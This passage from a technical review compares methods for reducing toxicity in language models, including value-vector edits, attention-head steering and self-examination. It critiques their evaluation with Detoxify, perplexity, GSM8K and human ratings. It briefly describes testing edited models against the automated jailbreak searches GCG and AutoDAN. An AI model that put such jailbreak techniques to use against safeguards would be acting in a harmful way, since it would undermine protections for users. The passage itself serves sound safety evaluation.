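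Training a probe instead of using a word list doesn't solve the problem. Lee et al. and Yang et al. trained their toxicity probes on comments from a Jigsaw competition. Yang et al. then evaluated their edits with Detoxify, whose training data came from the same series of competitions. If the people who labelled these comments mistook harmless slang for abuse, the probe and the classifier could both have learned the mistake, and suppressing that slang would improve the edit's score.

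The reductions in toxicity aren't meaningless, since removing random directions didn't have the same effect. But the circularity makes it hard to tell how much of the reduction a person would notice, or whether it extends to hostility without rude words.

### Toxicity without swear words

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) included subtler forms of toxicity in their tests. Their method steers attention heads instead of editing feed-forward layers, so their results are not direct evidence about value vectors, but the same measurement problems apply.

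To decide which heads to steer, they estimate the probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a feature Z and toxicity Y, this is the probability that the text would be toxic if Z were present and would not be toxic if Z were absent:

PNS = P(Y = 1 when Z = 1, and Y = 0 when Z = 0)

Researchers can't observe both cases for the same text. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound from a linear model that predicts toxicity from one head's output, together with a summary of the context that all heads share. They acknowledge that this does not amount to full proof of causation. For each selected head, they then change the output z to

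z′ = z + ασd

where d is the average difference between the head's outputs on non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences, σ is the spread of the head's activations and α is the strength.

They compared this with a standard method that selects heads by how accurately a linear classifier can detect toxicity from each head's output. The table gives average Detoxify scores for LLaMA-3-8B. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about groups of people, Implicit Hate contains hate speech that is often indirect, and ParaDetox contains openly toxic sentences.

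| Prompts | No steering | Heads chosen by classifier accuracy | Heads chosen by PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 |
| Implicit Hate | 0.299 | 0.236 | 0.214 |
| ParaDetox | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.364 |

Toxicity scores fell by 28 percent on Implicit Hate, slightly more than the 23 percent on ParaDetox. This is weak evidence that the method works without swear words, because the classifier, Detoxify, cannot be relied on to recognise indirect hate. It was trained on Jigsaw's labels, and Jigsaw's Perspective API often misses such text. The scores may have fallen mainly because a minority of continuations became less explicit.

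Human ratings are more informative here. Wang and colleagues had two people rate LLaMA-3-8B's continuations of 60 prompts, 20 from each dataset, without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 24.0 percent of the original continuations and 18.4 percent of the steered ones toxic, a difference of only about three continuations, while the raters disagreed on about eight of every 60. Both raters co-wrote the paper, and the published averages combine all three datasets. The result agrees with the automatic scores, but the difference is too small to confirm an effect on indirect hate.

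Another experiment suggests that attention heads, as well as feed-forward layers, contribute to toxicity. Wang and colleagues switched off the 36 of LLaMA-3-8B's 1,024 heads with the highest PNS scores, without any steering. The model's toxicity on ToxiGen prompts fell by 16 percent, though perplexity rose from 13.0 to 16.1.

### Damage that perplexity misses

Most studies check for side effects by measuring perplexity on Wikipedia articles. This is a reasonable test of whether an edit has broken the model, but the articles rarely contain the kinds of words the edits target. The model also sees the article's actual preceding text at every step, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

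In their strongest setting, Yang and colleagues shifted the coefficients of 80 percent of the neurons in Mistral 7B by 1 percent each. Toxicity fell from 0.507 to 0.038, and perplexity rose only from 5.8 to 5.9. But F1, which here measures how many words the model's continuations share with the real Wikipedia text, fell by 19 percent. In Gemma 2 2B, F1 also fell by 19 percent, while perplexity improved slightly.

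F1 has the opposite weakness, since it penalises a good continuation that uses different words. A 19 percent drop in F1 might mean the model has become less accurate or only that it phrases things differently. Duan and colleagues add a measure of fluency based on how varied the two-word and three-word sequences are. This can detect repetition, but it can miss nonsense if the wording is varied.

Shaik and colleagues score each method by the harmonic mean of T and 1/(1 + |P|), where T is the proportional drop in toxicity and P is the proportional change in perplexity. EigenShift scores about 0.60 on LLaMA-2 7B. A single score makes methods easy to rank, but errors in either measurement carry over into the ranking. The score also falls as much when perplexity improves as when it worsens by the same proportion.

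Tests of specific abilities can reveal losses that perplexity does not. Wang and colleagues tested their steered models on grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The table shows the results at the default strength for each model, next to toxicity and perplexity on ToxiGen prompts. The perplexity is that of the text the models generated.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | GSM8K accuracy |
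|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.250 → 0.183 | 13.0 → 13.0 | 51.4% → 46.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.256 → 0.152 | 9.5 → 10.3 | 75.0% → 71.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.159 → 0.121 | 9.4 → 10.8 | 64.3% → 59.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.178 → 0.144 | 12.2 → 12.8 | 46.0% → 40.5% |

All four models scored 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points lower in mathematics, and LLaMA-3-8B did so with no visible change in perplexity. Wang and colleagues consider the losses small and conclude that the selected heads are largely separate from those used for reasoning. That conclusion seems too generous, because mathematics has nothing to do with insults and a perfectly targeted method would not affect it. Steering the same number of random heads would show whether the losses are unusually small.

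An edited model may also become worse at recognising toxicity. Shaik and colleagues found that in models of the same general type as GPT-2 and Llama, internal vectors separate toxic from harmless comments best about 60 to 80 percent of the way through the network. ProFS and GLOSS both edit layers in this range.

EigenShift leaves those layers unchanged, but a direct test would compare how accurately the original and edited models label the same comments, including some that only quote an insult.

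### Are simpler methods as good?

If a model can avoid toxic text when asked to, there is less reason to edit its weights. Duan and colleagues compared GLOSS with two methods that leave the weights unchanged. Self-Reminder adds an instruction to be responsible and not to produce harmful or offensive content. Self-Examination has the model rate its own output for harm. If the rating is above 0.5, it tries again, up to three times, and then refuses to answer. The table gives Detoxify scores on *RealToxicityPrompts*.

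| Model | Unedited | Self-Reminder | Self-Examination | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.413 | 0.275 | 0.262 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.343 | 0.304 | 0.283 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.343 | 0.243 | 0.253 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.359 | 0.248 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.395 | 0.276 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.423 | 0.242 | 0.214 |

GLOSS had the lowest score in five of the six models, but its lead over Self-Examination was mostly small. On a second set of about 1,500 English prompts, Self-Examination did better in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. It also preserved word choice better than GLOSS in every model.

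Self-Examination has two advantages in this comparison that have little to do with the quality of its text. First, it can lower its average toxicity score by refusing more often, because a refusal contains no insults and the averages don't distinguish it from a polite answer. Second, its perplexity stays almost the same because its weights do, and a perplexity test on existing text doesn't measure the effect of refusals or extra attempts. The method also needs more computation, since the model has to check every answer and may have to write several.

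The simple instruction did much worse than GLOSS, but the test was not very favourable to instructions because the Qwen3 models were base versions, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A chat model would probably respond better. On present evidence, the edit is clearly better than a one-sentence instruction in base models and about as good as an automatic check. Duan and colleagues call for comparisons with more prompting methods.

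Wang and colleagues did not compare their steering with a prompt baseline, although their instruction-tuned models would have been well suited to that test. Steering also roughly doubled the time per prompt in LLaMA-3-8B, from 1.35 to 2.72 seconds, so a well-written instruction might be faster as well as simpler.

A toxicity score doesn't measure how easily a method can be undone, and here editing has an advantage. Someone who downloads a model can delete an instruction or skip the self-check, but would need further training or another edit to undo a change to the weights.

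### Larger models, longer answers and harmful requests

The results transfer reasonably well between sets of toxic prompts. Wang and colleagues computed steering vectors from ToxiGen and applied them to the other two datasets. In LLaMA-3-8B, toxicity was 0.216 on Implicit Hate and 0.363 on ParaDetox, almost the same as with vectors computed from each dataset itself. The steering therefore doesn't depend on the wording of one dataset, although the same classifier, Detoxify, scored all three.

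It is less certain that these results transfer to larger models. Wang and colleagues also steered Vicuna-13B with four combinations of heads and strength. The best one lowered toxicity only from 0.213 to 0.204, and another raised it slightly. A 4 percent reduction is weak support for their claim to have confirmed that the approach works in larger models. GLOSS worked well on the largest model that Duan and colleagues edited, which has 14 billion parameters, but they note that its effect on larger models is unknown.

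Another limitation is that Duan and colleagues scored only the first 10 tokens of each continuation, or about seven or eight words. A model can complete an insult in that space, but it can't become hostile over several paragraphs or get stuck in a loop. The edited Qwen3-8B did get stuck in one sample, but the first 10 tokens would contain hardly any of the repetition.

The results are also weak evidence of whether a model will help someone do harm. A calm, detailed explanation of how to poison a neighbour contains no rude words, so it would get a much lower toxicity score than a harmless insult in a novel. Removing the directions for swear words has no obvious effect on a model's knowledge of poisons, so developers who want to prevent harmful assistance need to measure it separately.

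Duan and colleagues tested GLOSS against GCG and AutoDAN, two methods that search for jailbreaks automatically. The edited Qwen3 models kept low toxicity scores, and the researchers conclude that the edit makes the models less able to generate harmful content. But they ran the attacks on *RealToxicityPrompts* and scored the results with Detoxify, so the experiment supports a narrower claim, that it is hard to make the edited models produce rude language.

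The table compares the evidence for the main kinds of edit. None of the main experiments it lists measured whether the model would help with harmful requests.

| Edit and study | Models | Tested with | Not tested in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning up polite value vectors (Geva and colleagues) | GPT-2 Medium | Perspective API, perplexity | Human ratings, random vectors of equal strength |
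| Subtracting a toxic value vector (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-2 Medium | Perspective API, perplexity, F1 | Random vectors |
| Shifting many coefficients (Yang and colleagues) | Four base models, up to 8 billion parameters | Detoxify, perplexity, F1 | Instruction-tuned models |
| Projecting out toxic directions (Duan and colleagues) | Six models, 4 to 14 billion parameters | Detoxify, perplexity, repetition, word choice, random directions, jailbreaks | Human ratings, larger models |
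| Weakening directions in the unembedding matrix (Shaik and colleagues) | Five models, up to 7 billion parameters | Toxicity classifier, perplexity, three MMLU subjects | Recognition of toxic text |
| Steering attention heads (Wang and colleagues) | Instruction-tuned models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Detoxify, perplexity, fluency, mathematics, human ratings for 60 prompts | Comparison with prompting |
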